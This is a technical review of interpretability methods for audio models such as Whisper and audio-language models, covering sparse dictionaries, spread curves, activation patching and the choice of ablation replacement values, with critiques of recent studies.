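A researcher can describe a layer by its single units, by directions or by the features of a learned dictionary. Single units need no fitting, and they are a natural choice where the network has just applied a nonlinear step to each unit separately, such as setting negative values to zero. The output of a Whisper encoder block does not come directly from such a step, so there is less reason to expect its units to correspond to meaningful properties.

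A direction is a weighted sum of units, such as A − B. The usual way to find one is to train a linear readout on sounds labelled with a property. The researcher has to choose the property in advance, so the method cannot reveal one that nobody thought to label. The readout will also use anything that correlates with the label in the training sounds, such as the type of microphone if one group of speakers was recorded with a different one.

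A sparse autoencoder learns many directions at once, without labels. If x is the list of activations in one frame, it calculates:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f is a list of feature activations, usually longer than x, and x̂ is the approximation of x rebuilt from f. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each frame from a few features. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and these directions together make up the dictionary.

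Dictionaries are given more features than there are units because of the superposition hypothesis, which proposes that a network can store more properties than it has units by giving each property a direction, so that one unit takes part in representing many unrelated properties. If so, a dictionary might separate the properties that the units mix. But its training rewards it only for reconstructing activations. In the two-unit example, the phoneme accounts for about 4% of the variance, so a dictionary with a tight limit on active features may represent loudness well and have no feature for the phoneme.

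### What dictionaries have found in audio models

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained dictionaries on every encoder layer of the small version of Whisper and the base version of HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and everyday sounds. Each dictionary has 6,144 features, eight per unit, and uses about 50 of them per frame. Replacing the activations in Whisper's last encoder layer with the dictionary's reconstructions raised its word error rate only from 5.1% to 5.2%, so the dictionary kept nearly everything Whisper needed for clean speech.

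Some features had a recognisable meaning. One in HuBERT's fourth layer detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6, where 1 would mean it found every whispered sample and no others. Others responded to laughter, sighs and sneezes, but no single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

Other properties took many features. For two-way distinctions such as a speaker's gender, the best 10 to 150 features held most of the relevant information. For accent and emotion, with five classes each, it took 500 to 3,000. Removing the information took about 2,000 features, so many features outside the best few also carried it. In recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet, Aparin and colleagues had to delete 1,152 features, 19% of the dictionary, to erase the letter A almost completely. Erasing the other vowels required deleting more than 27%. The paper presents this as a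 sign that the dictionary separates the vowels. It does to some extent, but a description that needs over a thousand features for one letter is not compact. In text models, erasing a concept such as gender or occupation takes only tens of features.

Aparin and colleagues report phoneme accuracies of 0.92 for Whisper's last layer and 0.89 for HuBERT's, but their scoring rule makes these results look more impressive than they are. They gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active, then counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. A frame with several active features can therefore have several labels, and the rule doesn't penalize the wrong ones, whereas an ordinary classifier has to choose one label.

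Naming the features is also harder for sound than for text. When Aparin and colleagues used a captioning model and a language model to describe features automatically, a feature active for the syllable "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". For this reason, *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids captions and fits linear maps from features to pitch, loudness and timbre. This method is more exact but finds only the acoustic properties chosen in advance.

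A dictionary also depends on the random numbers that start its training. Aparin and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the same HuBERT activations and counted the features that had a counterpart active on mostly the same sounds. They found 419 of these features in layer 1, 2,930 in layer 7, 4,295 in layer 10 and 3,164 in layer 12. Only 7% of the features in layer 1 are consistent, although the researchers write in their summary that over half of the features are.

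The figures for text models are lower, but the test was stricter. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), 1.1% to 3.9% of features had a unique partner pointing in nearly the same direction in a dictionary trained from another random start. Kurochkin (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offers a reassuring explanation. The stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones tend to lie in the same small regions of activation space, but each training run divides those regions differently, just as the vectors A and B span the same plane as A + B and A − B. If this also holds for audio models, "this region of the layer carries accent" is a safer claim than "feature 3,012 carries accent".

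Sometimes the meaningful object is a relation between features. In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) made three versions of each song, each a semitone higher than the last, and ran them through two music models, MuQ and MusicFM. They trained one dictionary per version and forced all three to use the same numbered features at the same moment. Features with the same number should then represent the same thing, shifted by a semitone from one dictionary to the next. By matching directions between dictionaries, they could follow a feature to its counterpart a semitone higher, then repeat the step from that counterpart.

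In both models, some of these sequences returned to the start after 12 steps. One ring of 12 features corresponded to the 12 major chords and another to the 12 minor chords. Only the ring as a whole represented "major chord". Because the rings close after an octave, their features seem to ignore which octave a chord is in, so energy at one fixed frequency can't explain them, though a weighted sum of energy across octaves might.

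Another ring is harder to explain that way. One of its features was active in a B-flat major song during chords built on E-flat, the fourth note of the scale, but not during other chords. The response therefore seems to depend on the key as well as the chord. Lin and Xia interpreted the rings by inspecting selected songs. Their method assumes that shifting the pitch is the right way to relate features, so it would miss musical relations that don't involve pitch.

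### Drawing a spread curve

Researchers can measure how widely information about a property is spread over a layer by training readouts on different numbers of units. They need three sets of sounds with no speakers in common. On the first set, they score each unit by how well it separates the classes by itself. On the second, they train one readout on the 8 top-ranked units and another on 8 units chosen at random, then continue with 32, 128 and 512 units, up to the whole layer. They repeat the random choice perhaps 20 times at each size. Finally, they measure the readouts' accuracy on the third set and plot it against the number of units.

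In a hypothetical layer of 5,000 units with a spread-out code, the two classes differ by 0.2 standard deviations in every unit, and the remaining variation is independent between units. An ideal readout of k such units separates the classes by 0.2 × √k standard deviations. In a second hypothetical layer of the same size with a concentrated code, eight units separate the classes by 1.41 standard deviations each, and the other 4,992 carry no information about the class.

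| Units in the readout | Spread-out code, any units | Concentrated code, top-ranked units | Concentrated code, random units (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 76% | 50% |
| 8 | 61% | 98% | 50% |
| 100 | 84% | 98% | 54% |
| 400 | 98% | 98% | 64% |

A readout that uses all 5,000 units, or even the top 400, can't distinguish these two layers. They differ when the readout uses only a few units, and in the gap between top-ranked and random units. Real layers are messier because their units share variation, such as loudness. A top-ranked set may also leave out units like B in the second version of the two-unit example, so its curve is a lower limit on what the best set of that size can do.

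Larger readouts also have more capacity. One with 2,000 inputs can fit almost any labels for 300 recordings, so only its accuracy on new speakers is informative. Every readout needs the same fitting procedure, including the same method for setting the penalty on large weights. Two controls help to separate the layer's contribution from the readout's. If the researcher shuffles the labels between training speakers, accuracy on new speakers should fall to chance at every readout size. If the untrained control gives the same curve as the trained network, training did not produce the spread of information across units.

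### Concentrated influence in models that judge cognitive impairment

A spread curve describes information that a researcher can decode. In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared such information with influence on a model's answer. They studied eight open audio-language models, which combine an audio encoder with a large language model that answers in text. The models received a recording of an older adult describing a drawing of a kitchen, a transcript of the description, or both, and had to choose between "cognitively healthy" and "cognitively impaired". The recordings came from two English-language collections, Pitt and PROCESS-2. The speakers in the impaired group had dementia.

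Five of the eight models performed well enough on the Pitt recordings to study further. One of the other three classified every speaker as impaired. For each kind of input, Zhao and colleagues chose 15 healthy and 15 impaired speakers whom the model had classified correctly and with some confidence. They measured how often each recorded unit in the language-model part was active for each group. The 0.5% of units with the largest differences formed two sets, one more active for healthy speakers and the other for impaired speakers. Each set had at most 2,211 units in the smallest of the five models and 23,592 in the largest.

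They then silenced one set of units by setting them to zero, and compared the model's decisions with those after silencing 20 control sets that had the same number of units in each layer. Seven of the 24 sets had a significantly larger effect than their controls. These seven were in three of the five models, and their effects were all in the expected direction. In the four strongest cases, silencing multiplied the odds of one answer by between 5 and 14, compared with an average of less than 1.2 for the controls.

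The most striking case was Kimi-Audio with an annotated transcript. Silencing its "healthy" units made it change its answer to "impaired" for 88% of the healthy speakers it had judged correctly, compared with 16% for the control sets. That 88% is only 23 people, because the reported accuracies imply that the model had judged just 26 of 40 healthy speakers correctly.

Six of the eight strongest sets passed a harder comparison with sets of equally active units, and three of the four strongest also passed on PROCESS-2. But this result applies to each set as a whole, not to its individual units. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the size of the Kimi-Audio set to 1% of units, its effect on the average probability of "impaired" fell from 0.27 to 0.06, so the added units largely cancelled the effect of the original ones.

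Zhao and colleagues also trained linear readouts on 297 recordings to predict the diagnosis from the average activation of each selected unit, then tested them on 107 other speakers. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen impaired speaker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The readouts had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. Readouts from the matched random units and from all the units did about as well as those from the selected units.

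This is expected from the table above, because each of these readouts has more than 4,000 units. The smaller readouts are more informative. With 8 units, the top-ranked ones beat random ones by 0.118 on average. The gap was 0.041 with 32 units and largely closed between 128 and 512. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, because very small random sets vary so much. The selected units may carry somewhat more diagnostic information, but many other units carry it too.

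The high scores are also weak evidence about hearing, because a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the transcript reached 0.91. A trained classifier can easily predict the diagnosis from this picture task, and many units reflect the words.

### How both results can be true

A readout depends on what makes units active, while a unit's influence depends on what the rest of the network does with its activation. Suppose 1,000 units each carry a little evidence of impairment, and the network adds it up into a score. A few other units lower every speaker's score by 2, and the model answers "impaired" if the result is above zero.

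Four speakers have results of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the model calls the first two healthy. After a researcher silences the few units, each result rises by 2, to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the model calls everyone impaired. The speakers are still in the same order, and a readout trained on a random few hundred of the 1,000 evidence units would work as well as before.

The real models behaved similarly. Silencing each of the four strongest sets moved most speakers' scores in the same direction, including those of speakers the model had misjudged. Adding one constant to every speaker's score accounted for 61% to 91% of the squared change. The speakers' ranking changed little, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. The AUC didn't change noticeably in two cases and fell by 0.04 and 0.06 in the other two. Most of the effect was therefore a shift in the model's bias towards one answer, with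 a smaller loss of its ability to tell speakers apart.

Other tests also suggest that much of this influence occurs near the choice of answer. Units selected using only speech also affected decisions based only on transcripts, so they can't belong only to a pathway for sound. In the two models where Zhao and colleagues could restrict silencing to parts of the input, silencing usually had its largest effect at the question and answer options that followed the recording. This pattern was less clear when the options were labelled with numbers instead of letters. The study didn't examine the audio encoders, so it can't show where the models extract signs of impairment from the voice.

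Influence can also be concentrated in a few groups of channels. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) studied a network that turns one person's brain recordings into speech. They replaced the network's activations for imagined speech with its activations for speech spoken aloud, which improved the output. Replacing a few top-ranked groups of channels helped more than replacing random groups of the same size, but the effect was not due to isolated units. The study measured influence on the quality of the decoded speech, not on a preference between two answers. Because the input was brain activity from a single participant, the result only hints at what an audio model might do.

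### Copies of a word across frames

A model can also spread information over time. Xiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?*, tested this in Qwen2-Audio, which passes 25 frames per second to its language model, and Kimi-Audio, which passes 12.5. They removed frames at one layer at a time and measured how many words the models then got wrong. The models needed most of the frames in early layers, but from layer 25 on they transcribed about as well as usual with roughly a quarter of them.

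Averaging neighbouring frames worked better than dropping some of them, so the dropped frames must have held useful information. Xiang and colleagues then merged successive frames with similar activations. At layer 30 of 32 in Qwen2-Audio, this reduced the sequence to 5.18% of its length, or about 1.3 frames per second, and merged groups often covered four or five words. The word error rate was 1.64%, compared with 1.65% for the unaltered model.

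The layers before layer 30 still had every frame, and attention could already have copied the words to the positions where the model writes its text. Only two layers remained to use the merged frames, so the result does not show that each remaining frame held several words. Removing all the sound frames at layer 30 would test whether the words had already been copied. If the transcripts stayed accurate, the late frames would be unnecessary, whatever they contained. Merging in the middle layers often caused repeated phrases and other errors, which is better evidence that individual frames matter.

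A localisation study therefore needs to count the frames that carry the information as well as the units. A word may be decodable from 20 units in each of 15 frames, and a readout that averages over time, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, can't show whether one frame would have been enough or all 15 were needed. Silencing the units in a single frame may have no effect if neighbouring frames encode the same word.

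### Distributed speech coding in the cortex

Neuroscientists often call speech coding in the brain distributed, but they can mean different things by it. Hamilton and colleagues' recordings suggest that speech processing is distributed across areas, with primary and nonprimary cortex processing different information in parallel. Within one area, a given phoneme could still be carried by a few neurons or by thousands, and surface electrodes cannot distinguish these cases because each electrode pools the activity of so many cells.

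Single-neuron recordings come closer to showing a distributed code like the one in the two-unit example. The neurons that Leonard and colleagues recorded typically responded to groups of consonants. If this is typical of neurons in general, the brain has to identify an /m/ from a combination of neurons, such as some that respond to nasals and others that respond to sounds made with the lips.

A researcher could draw a spread curve for these neurons, but it would stop at a few hundred, and Leonard and colleagues recorded only some of them at the same time. If the activity of two neurons rises and falls together from moment to moment, a readout can subtract one from the other only if both were recorded together. Pooling neurons from different patients loses these shared changes, so the curve could make the code look weaker or stronger than it is.

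In a network, the curve can include every unit, all recorded in the same run, but its shape still depends on what is counted. The phoneme in the opening example takes two units but only one direction. A dictionary might use one feature or a hundred, and another random start might change that number. All of these descriptions can fit the same activations equally well, and recording the activations more completely does not favour any of them. Anyone who claims that a layer spreads a property over 500 units should therefore explain why they counted units, and give the result for at least one other description.

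## Silencing and replacing activations

A readout may identify a phoneme perfectly from the difference between two activations, A − B, even if no later layer subtracts B from A. To find out whether the network uses the difference, a researcher has to change it during a run and measure the effect on the output. In a frozen network, the change can be as small as one unit in one frame, and the next run starts from the intact network. But the researcher must replace the old activation with another number, and the choice of number can determine whether the unit appears to matter.

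### Target, sounds and output measure

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide based on work with language models, recommends starting with large targets and moving to smaller ones. In Whisper's encoder, the target could be a block's whole output, an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a block), a direction or a single unit. The researcher also chooses which frames to change. A 0.4-second word spans 20 frames, but attention may have copied information about it into others.

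Changing a direction means changing many units a little. If h is the list of activations in one frame and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h + (v − d·h) d

sets the value along d to v and leaves everything at right angles to d alone. In the two-unit example, a /b/ at loudness 5 gives A = 6 and B = 4. Replacing the value along A − B with the value for /p/ gives A = 4 and B = 6. The sum A + B, which depends only on loudness, is still 10.

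To study how Whisper distinguishes "peach" from "beach", a researcher needs two recordings that differ in the first consonant and as little else as possible. Their timing has to match so that frame 300 falls at the same point in the word in both. One way to do this is to make the second recording from the first by replacing its consonant with another of the same length.

The output measure, m, could be the difference between the scores that the decoder gives to "peach" and "beach" at the same point, after the same earlier text. This is more sensitive than the transcript, which changes only when one word overtakes another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, prefer such a difference to a probability. A probability that is already near zero can hardly fall further, so using one may miss parts of the network that work against the right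 answer. The difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both scores equally.

Let m(x) be the measure for sound x in an unaltered run, a(x) the target's activation, and m(x; a ← v) the measure when the researcher sets the target to v. Then:

ablation effect = m(x) − m(x; a ← v)

patching effect = m(x; a ← a(x′)) − m(x)

In ablation, v does not depend on x. In patching, the researcher first runs another sound, x′, and saves its activation, then runs x with that activation in place and lets the network compute everything after it as usual. Dividing the patching effect by the full difference between the two sounds gives the recovered fraction:

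R = [m(x; a ← a(x′)) − m(x)] / [m(x′) − m(x)]

Suppose m is 4 for "peach" and −2 for "beach", and rises to 1 when the "beach" run receives the target's activation from "peach". R is then 3/6, or 0.5. R can also exceed 1 or fall below 0. If the unaltered model barely distinguishes the two sounds, the denominator is close to zero and R becomes meaningless. Researchers have to leave such pairs out, which limits the result to sounds the model already distinguishes well.

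Patching "peach" activations into the "beach" run tests whether the target is sufficient to produce "peach", and patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. In one case, a later unit becomes active only if two earlier units are both active, as they are for "peach" but not for "beach". Patching just one of them into the "beach" run has no effect because the other is still inactive, but patching either one into the "peach" run switches the later unit off. If one active unit is enough, patching either one into the "beach" run switches the later unit on, but patching just one into the "peach" run has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction may therefore miss both units.

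### Silence in a brain and zero in a network

Neuroscientists have no tool that is both this precise and this reversible. A lesion is permanent, often damages fibres that pass through the tissue, and gives the rest of the brain time to adapt before testing. Cooling can silence several millimetres of cortex for minutes, and the tissue recovers as it warms. Electrical stimulation starts and stops within milliseconds, but the current spreads. Optogenetics is the most selective of these methods. Researchers add a gene that makes chosen cells sensitive to light, then use light to excite or silence them with millisecond timing. Because this requires genetic modification, most of the work is in animals. The light also usually reaches many cells at once.

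A neuron can be silent, although silence isn't neutral for cells that normally fire all the time. The units in a Whisper block's output, however, take positive and negative values, and 0 doesn't inherently mean "no information". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages instead. Researchers can control exactly which units they change in a network, which neuroscientists struggle to do with cells, but they have to decide what counts as removing a unit.

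### One unit and six replacement values

In an invented example, a unit's activation is 4 on a speech clip and 2 on a noise clip. Half of the sounds in the collection are like the speech clip and half are like the noise clip, so the unit's average activation is 3. The next stage outputs max(0, activation − 1), which is 3 for the speech clip.

| Replacement | Value | Fall in output | Question it answers |
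|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | What if the unit's whole contribution disappeared, including the part common to all sounds? |
| Mean | 3 | 1 | How much does this clip's departure from the average matter? |
| Value from a random sound | 4 or 2 | 0 or 2 | What if the activation had nothing to do with the clip? |
| Value from the noise clip | 2 | 2 | How much of the difference between this speech and noise passes through the unit? |
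| Value from an equally active speech clip | 4 | 0 | How much of the difference between these two speech clips passes through the unit? |
| Best constant | 3 | 1 | How well could the network do without the unit's information about the clip? |

In the last row, the best constant is the one that minimises the squared error in the next stage's output over the whole collection. Here it equals the mean, but this is not true in general. If the unit's activation were 0 on three clips and 12 on a fourth, the mean would still be 3, but the best constant would be 3.75.

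All six rows are correct, and the fall ranges from 0 to 3 for the same unit and the same clip. The fall is 0 with the other speech clip because both clips activate the unit equally, so it doesn't show that the unit is unimportant for speech. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example from text. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds the parts of a model that distinguish the two people, but misses any part that responds to political leaders in general.

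*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the gap between the first two rows by splitting an activation into its average and its departure from that average, which are 3 and 1 here. Replacing the activation with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the departure. The study used zero because the mean-ablation variants it tried often barely distinguished between groups of attention heads. Zero is a reasonable choice for testing whether a model can do without the heads entirely, but the measured effect then includes the loss of a constant that may have nothing to do with the task.

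*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats every replacement as a push of a certain size, measured on a scale where the presented input's activation is +1, its partner's is −1 and the midpoint between them is 0. For the speech and noise clips, the midpoint is a raw activation of 3, so the mean lands at 0 on this scale, the noise value at −1 and zero activation at −3. Setting the unit to zero therefore pushes it three times as far from the midpoint as real noise does, rather than leaving it neutral between speech and noise.

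### Deleting information and inserting false information

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. Deletion removes information about the input that later stages needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state that never arose in training. Researchers assessing a unit's importance usually want to measure only the effect of deletion.

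Spoofing can happen even when every replacement value is natural. In the two-unit example, a quiet /p/ at loudness 2 gives A = 1 and B = 3, and a loud /p/ at loudness 8 gives A = 7 and B = 9. If a researcher patches only A from the loud clip into the quiet one, A − B becomes 4, while a real /b/ gives 2. The patched activations therefore carry the signature of an exaggerated /b/, although both clips were /p/. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention often produce activations outside a network's natural range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that patching estimates also contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

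Li and Janson's remedy is to replace the target with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the v that minimises E[ L( f(x; a ← v), f(x) ) ]

Here f(x) is the network's normal output, f(x; a ← v) is its output with the target set to v, L measures the difference between the two, and E is the average over inputs. Gradient descent starting from the mean usually finds a good value. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less harm on average than the best constant, because drawing random values amounts to using many constants in turn, and their average harm can't be lower than that of the best one. By this argument, any additional harm from zero, the mean or a random value must come from spoofing.

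Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, replacing the activation with the best constant had 33% of the effect of replacing it with the mean, 18% of the effect of using a random value and 11% of the effect of using zero. Most of the effect of zero ablation in this test therefore came from something other than lost information.

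The choice of replacement value also changed the ranking of components. As a counterfactual benchmark, Li and Janson replaced each activation with its value from the same sentence with different names. The ranking from the best constant had a correlation of 0.91 with the benchmark ranking, compared with 0.83 for the mean and for random values, and 0.59 for zero.

The best constant has to be fitted again for every target, collection of sounds and output measure, so searching thousands of units this way takes a lot of computation. The effect measured with it is also a lower bound on importance in a narrow sense, since the same information may be available elsewhere in the network. For a short list of units, though, a large effect measured with the best constant is much stronger evidence of importance than one measured with zero.

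The choice of replacement value matters more when researchers keep a few components and replace everything else, which tests whether those components are sufficient. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of language models, removing the chosen components gave results within seven percentage points of each other whether the replacement was zero, the mean or random values. When the study instead kept only those components, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero and 3% with random values. With so much of the network replaced, the result depended more on the replacement values than on the components kept.

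### Noise or another sound

Noise seems a natural replacement for speech, and it needs no carefully matched recording. The equivalent in text is to add random noise to the numbers that represent the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping those words for similar ones, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" in the factual prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". They then restored activations from the clean run and measured how far the answer recovered. In a larger version of GPT-2, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as with swapped words, where it nearly disappeared.

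In the task with the two names, Zhang and Nanda found evidence that noise had damaged the mechanism itself. Certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name into the answer, and on clean sentences they gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the names preserved this pattern, with the names' roles exchanged. When noise was added instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads brought back the full score difference in the swapped sentences (1.04) but less than half of it in the noisy ones (0.49), so the noise had evidently reached the copying heads by other routes.

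Researchers have also patched Whisper with activations from a white-noise clip. Because the clip is a real sound, its activations may disrupt the network less than random numbers added inside it. But white noise differs from speech in many ways, and any of them could cause a large effect. Patching activations from "beach" into "peach" tests a much narrower difference.

For testing claims about processing beyond acoustics, a model-matched version of the sound is a useful source of replacement activations because it keeps what the acoustic reference model can describe and removes the rest. If patching from matched speech changes the transcript much less than patching from noise does, most of the damage from noise was acoustic. However, matched speech has two of the problems discussed earlier. It is unfamiliar to the network, and a match over ten seconds does not line up frame by frame with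 the original. Averaging the target's activation over the matched clip avoids the alignment problem but tests only the average.

### Prosody that models represent but underuse

Prosody is the pitch, timing and loudness of speech, which can turn a statement into a question or convey anger. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) asked why audio-language models often misjudge it. They studied four models using recordings in which speakers say the same or nearly the same words in different ways: 430 questions and statements, and two larger collections of emotional speech.

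The researchers first looked for the answer inside each model by applying the model's own output weights to its intermediate layers, at the position where it begins to write. In eight of eleven combinations of model and recordings, a late layer separated the classes well. In seven of those eight, the model used this information only partly or not at all in its answers. DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every question and every statement, although a linear readout of one of its late layers could separate the two perfectly.

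To test whether the signal could affect the answer, Peng and Nuchged subtracted the average activations for one class from those for the other and added a multiple of this difference to the activations at the answer position. The scores moved in the expected direction in all 18 cases tested. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry clips that it labelled angry rather than neutral rose from 37% to 100%. But with larger multiples, some clips from the opposite class also changed label, and a model that labelled every clip angry would also score 100%. Peng and Nuchged therefore describe the effect as a bias towards one answer rather than a restored ability to hear the difference.

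They also patched activations between matched recordings from opposite classes, such as a question and a statement. In two models, they compared patching only the answer position with patching every position in the same late layer. Each cell below gives the change in the first-named class's score when the patch came from a clip of that class, followed by the change when it came from a clip of the other class.

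| Model and contrast | Answer position only | Every position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, question or statement | +1.15 / −1.15 | +1.15 / −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, happy or sad | +3.23 / −3.17 | +1.12 / −1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, angry or neutral | +3.37 / −3.38 | +3.23 / −1.20 |
| Phi-4, question or statement | +1.69 / −1.80 | +3.19 / +1.65 |
| Phi-4, happy or sad | +1.00 / −1.08 | −0.10 / −2.89 |
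| Phi-4, angry or neutral | +0.54 / −0.47 | −0.37 / −0.46 |

Patching the answer position in layer 1 had almost no effect, which shows that the act of patching does not itself shift the answers. This is a weak control, however, because the patch probably replaces the state with a nearly identical one. The answer position follows the same question text in both runs, and by layer 1 it has had little chance to receive information about the sound. A stricter control would patch the late layer with the state from another clip of the same class.

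The results in the last column are probably irregular because the recordings differed in length and the patch put activations in the wrong places. If two runs have the same number of positions, replacing the activations at every position in a layer makes all later computation identical to that of the other run. The model should then give the other clip's answer, and the two numbers in each cell should be equal and opposite, but they are not. This explanation is simpler than that of Peng and Nuchged, who take the irregular results as further evidence that the answer position is what matters.

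The results from the answer position are more convincing, but they come from very late in the network. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the patch was in layer 26 of 28, where the state already contains much of the model's leaning towards one answer, so we would expect replacing it to have an effect. The study shows that late prosodic information can influence the answer, but it doesn't show where the model analyses prosody.

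The form of the edit also mattered. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, adding the difference between the class averages never changed a "statement" answer at any strength tested, but raising 54 features of a learned dictionary at the same position increased the share of questions recognised from 3% to 100%. Testing only the first edit would have suggested that this layer could not influence the answer.

### Silencing emotion-sensitive units

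In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) always replaced activations with zero but varied how they chose the units. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 on three collections of emotional speech. For each model, they used the clips it had labelled correctly to measure how often each recorded unit in its language-model part was active for each emotion.

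They ranked the units by how often a unit was active for an emotion, by how unevenly its activity was spread across emotions, by how far its activity for one emotion differed from its average across all emotions, and by the gap between its highest and second-highest emotions. They then set the top 0.5% to zero. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the emotion used to choose the units and then for the other emotions.

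| Units chosen by | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Unevenness | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Departure from average | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin over runner-up | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

Random sets of the same size changed accuracy by half a point or less. Silencing the most active units in Audio Flamingo 3 had the largest effect in the table, lowering accuracy by about 35 points on every emotion, probably because the model needs those units for almost everything. That makes it the least informative result about emotion. Only the last two methods lowered accuracy mostly on one emotion, and they did so in all three models.

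The random sets were not matched to the chosen ones for activity, and setting a unit to zero changes it more if it was active, so silencing the chosen units may have done more general damage. The selective pattern makes this less of a worry, because general damage should affect all emotions. A shift in the model's preference among answers is harder to rule out. If silencing the "anger" units makes a model less likely to answer "anger" to any clip, it will miss angry clips and may become slightly more accurate on the others. With the margin method, accuracy on the other emotions did rise slightly in all three models.

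Setting these units to zero is easier to interpret than zeroing Whisper's block outputs, because each unit is a gate that multiplies another value, so zeroing it removes exactly that unit's contribution. But the method based on departure from the average also selects units that are unusually inactive for an emotion. Zeroing such a unit may bring it closer to its normal state for that emotion, so ablating a single set could remove the evidence some units carry and strengthen the evidence others carry. Repeating the test with each unit set to its mean would help separate these cases.

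Silencing larger sets of units strengthened the effect on the chosen emotion but also did more harm to the others, so Zhao, Schuller and Sisman settled on 0.5%. Amplifying the same units raised accuracy on the chosen emotion by about two to three points with the two selective methods. As with prosody, all the interventions were in the language-model part, so they did not test the audio encoder.

### Every unit but not every combination

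A researcher with full access to a model can silence any set of units, but there are too many possible sets to test them all. At an assumed ten runs per second, silencing each of the 40,960 distinct units in Whisper's largest encoder in turn would take a little over an hour for a single clip. Silencing each of the roughly 839 million pairs would take 2.7 years for one clip or 266 years for a hundred. The 11.5 trillion groups of three would take about 36,000 years for one clip.

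Silencing units one at a time misses any function that two units can each perform alone, because the function is lost only when both are silenced. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this in GPT-2 small, which has backup heads that take over when others fail. Ranking heads by the effect of silencing each alone identified the backups with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value (chance is 0.5). A ranking based on silencing heads together reached 0.94 to 0.97 with all four replacement values tested. Results can therefore depend on the replacement value partly because units are tested one at a time.

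Testing large targets before small ones reduces the number of runs, but it can fail when the effects of a group's parts cancel out. A group can also have a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers of the larger GPT-2 together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The layers may do something together that none does alone, so the peak can't be attributed to the middle layer of the window.

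Results from the emotion study hint at similar interactions in audio models. Amplifying the units for all emotions at once raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on one dataset from 59.5% to 61.6%, but lowered Kimi-Audio's from 64.6% to 60.7%. The sets of units for different emotions may interfere with one another in Kimi-Audio, though Zhao, Schuller and Sisman did not test them in pairs.

### Estimating effects from gradients

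Gradients offer a cheaper way to screen single units. The method, which Nanda describes in *Attribution Patching* (2023), estimates the effect of a patch from two normal runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients:

estimated effect = (a(x′) − a(x)) × ∂m/∂a

The last term is the slope of the output measure with respect to the target's activation in the unaltered run of x. Three passes give an estimate for every unit in every frame. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than real patching for each attention head at each of 100 positions in the larger GPT-2.

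The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the old and new values. In the toy case, the slope at 4 is 1, so replacing 4 with 2 gives an estimated fall of 2, which is correct. Replacing 4 with 0 gives an estimated fall of 4, but the true fall is 3 because the output can't go below zero. The estimate can also miss an effect completely. If the unit starts at 0.5, the output and slope are both 0, so the estimated effect of patching in a 4 is 0, but the true effect is a rise of 3.

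In GPT-2 small, *Attribution Patching* found that its linear estimates agreed well with real patching for single heads and most layer outputs, but poorly for the first feed-forward layer and for the entire state passed between layers. This fits the assumption of linearity, since replacing a whole state is a much larger change than replacing one head's output.

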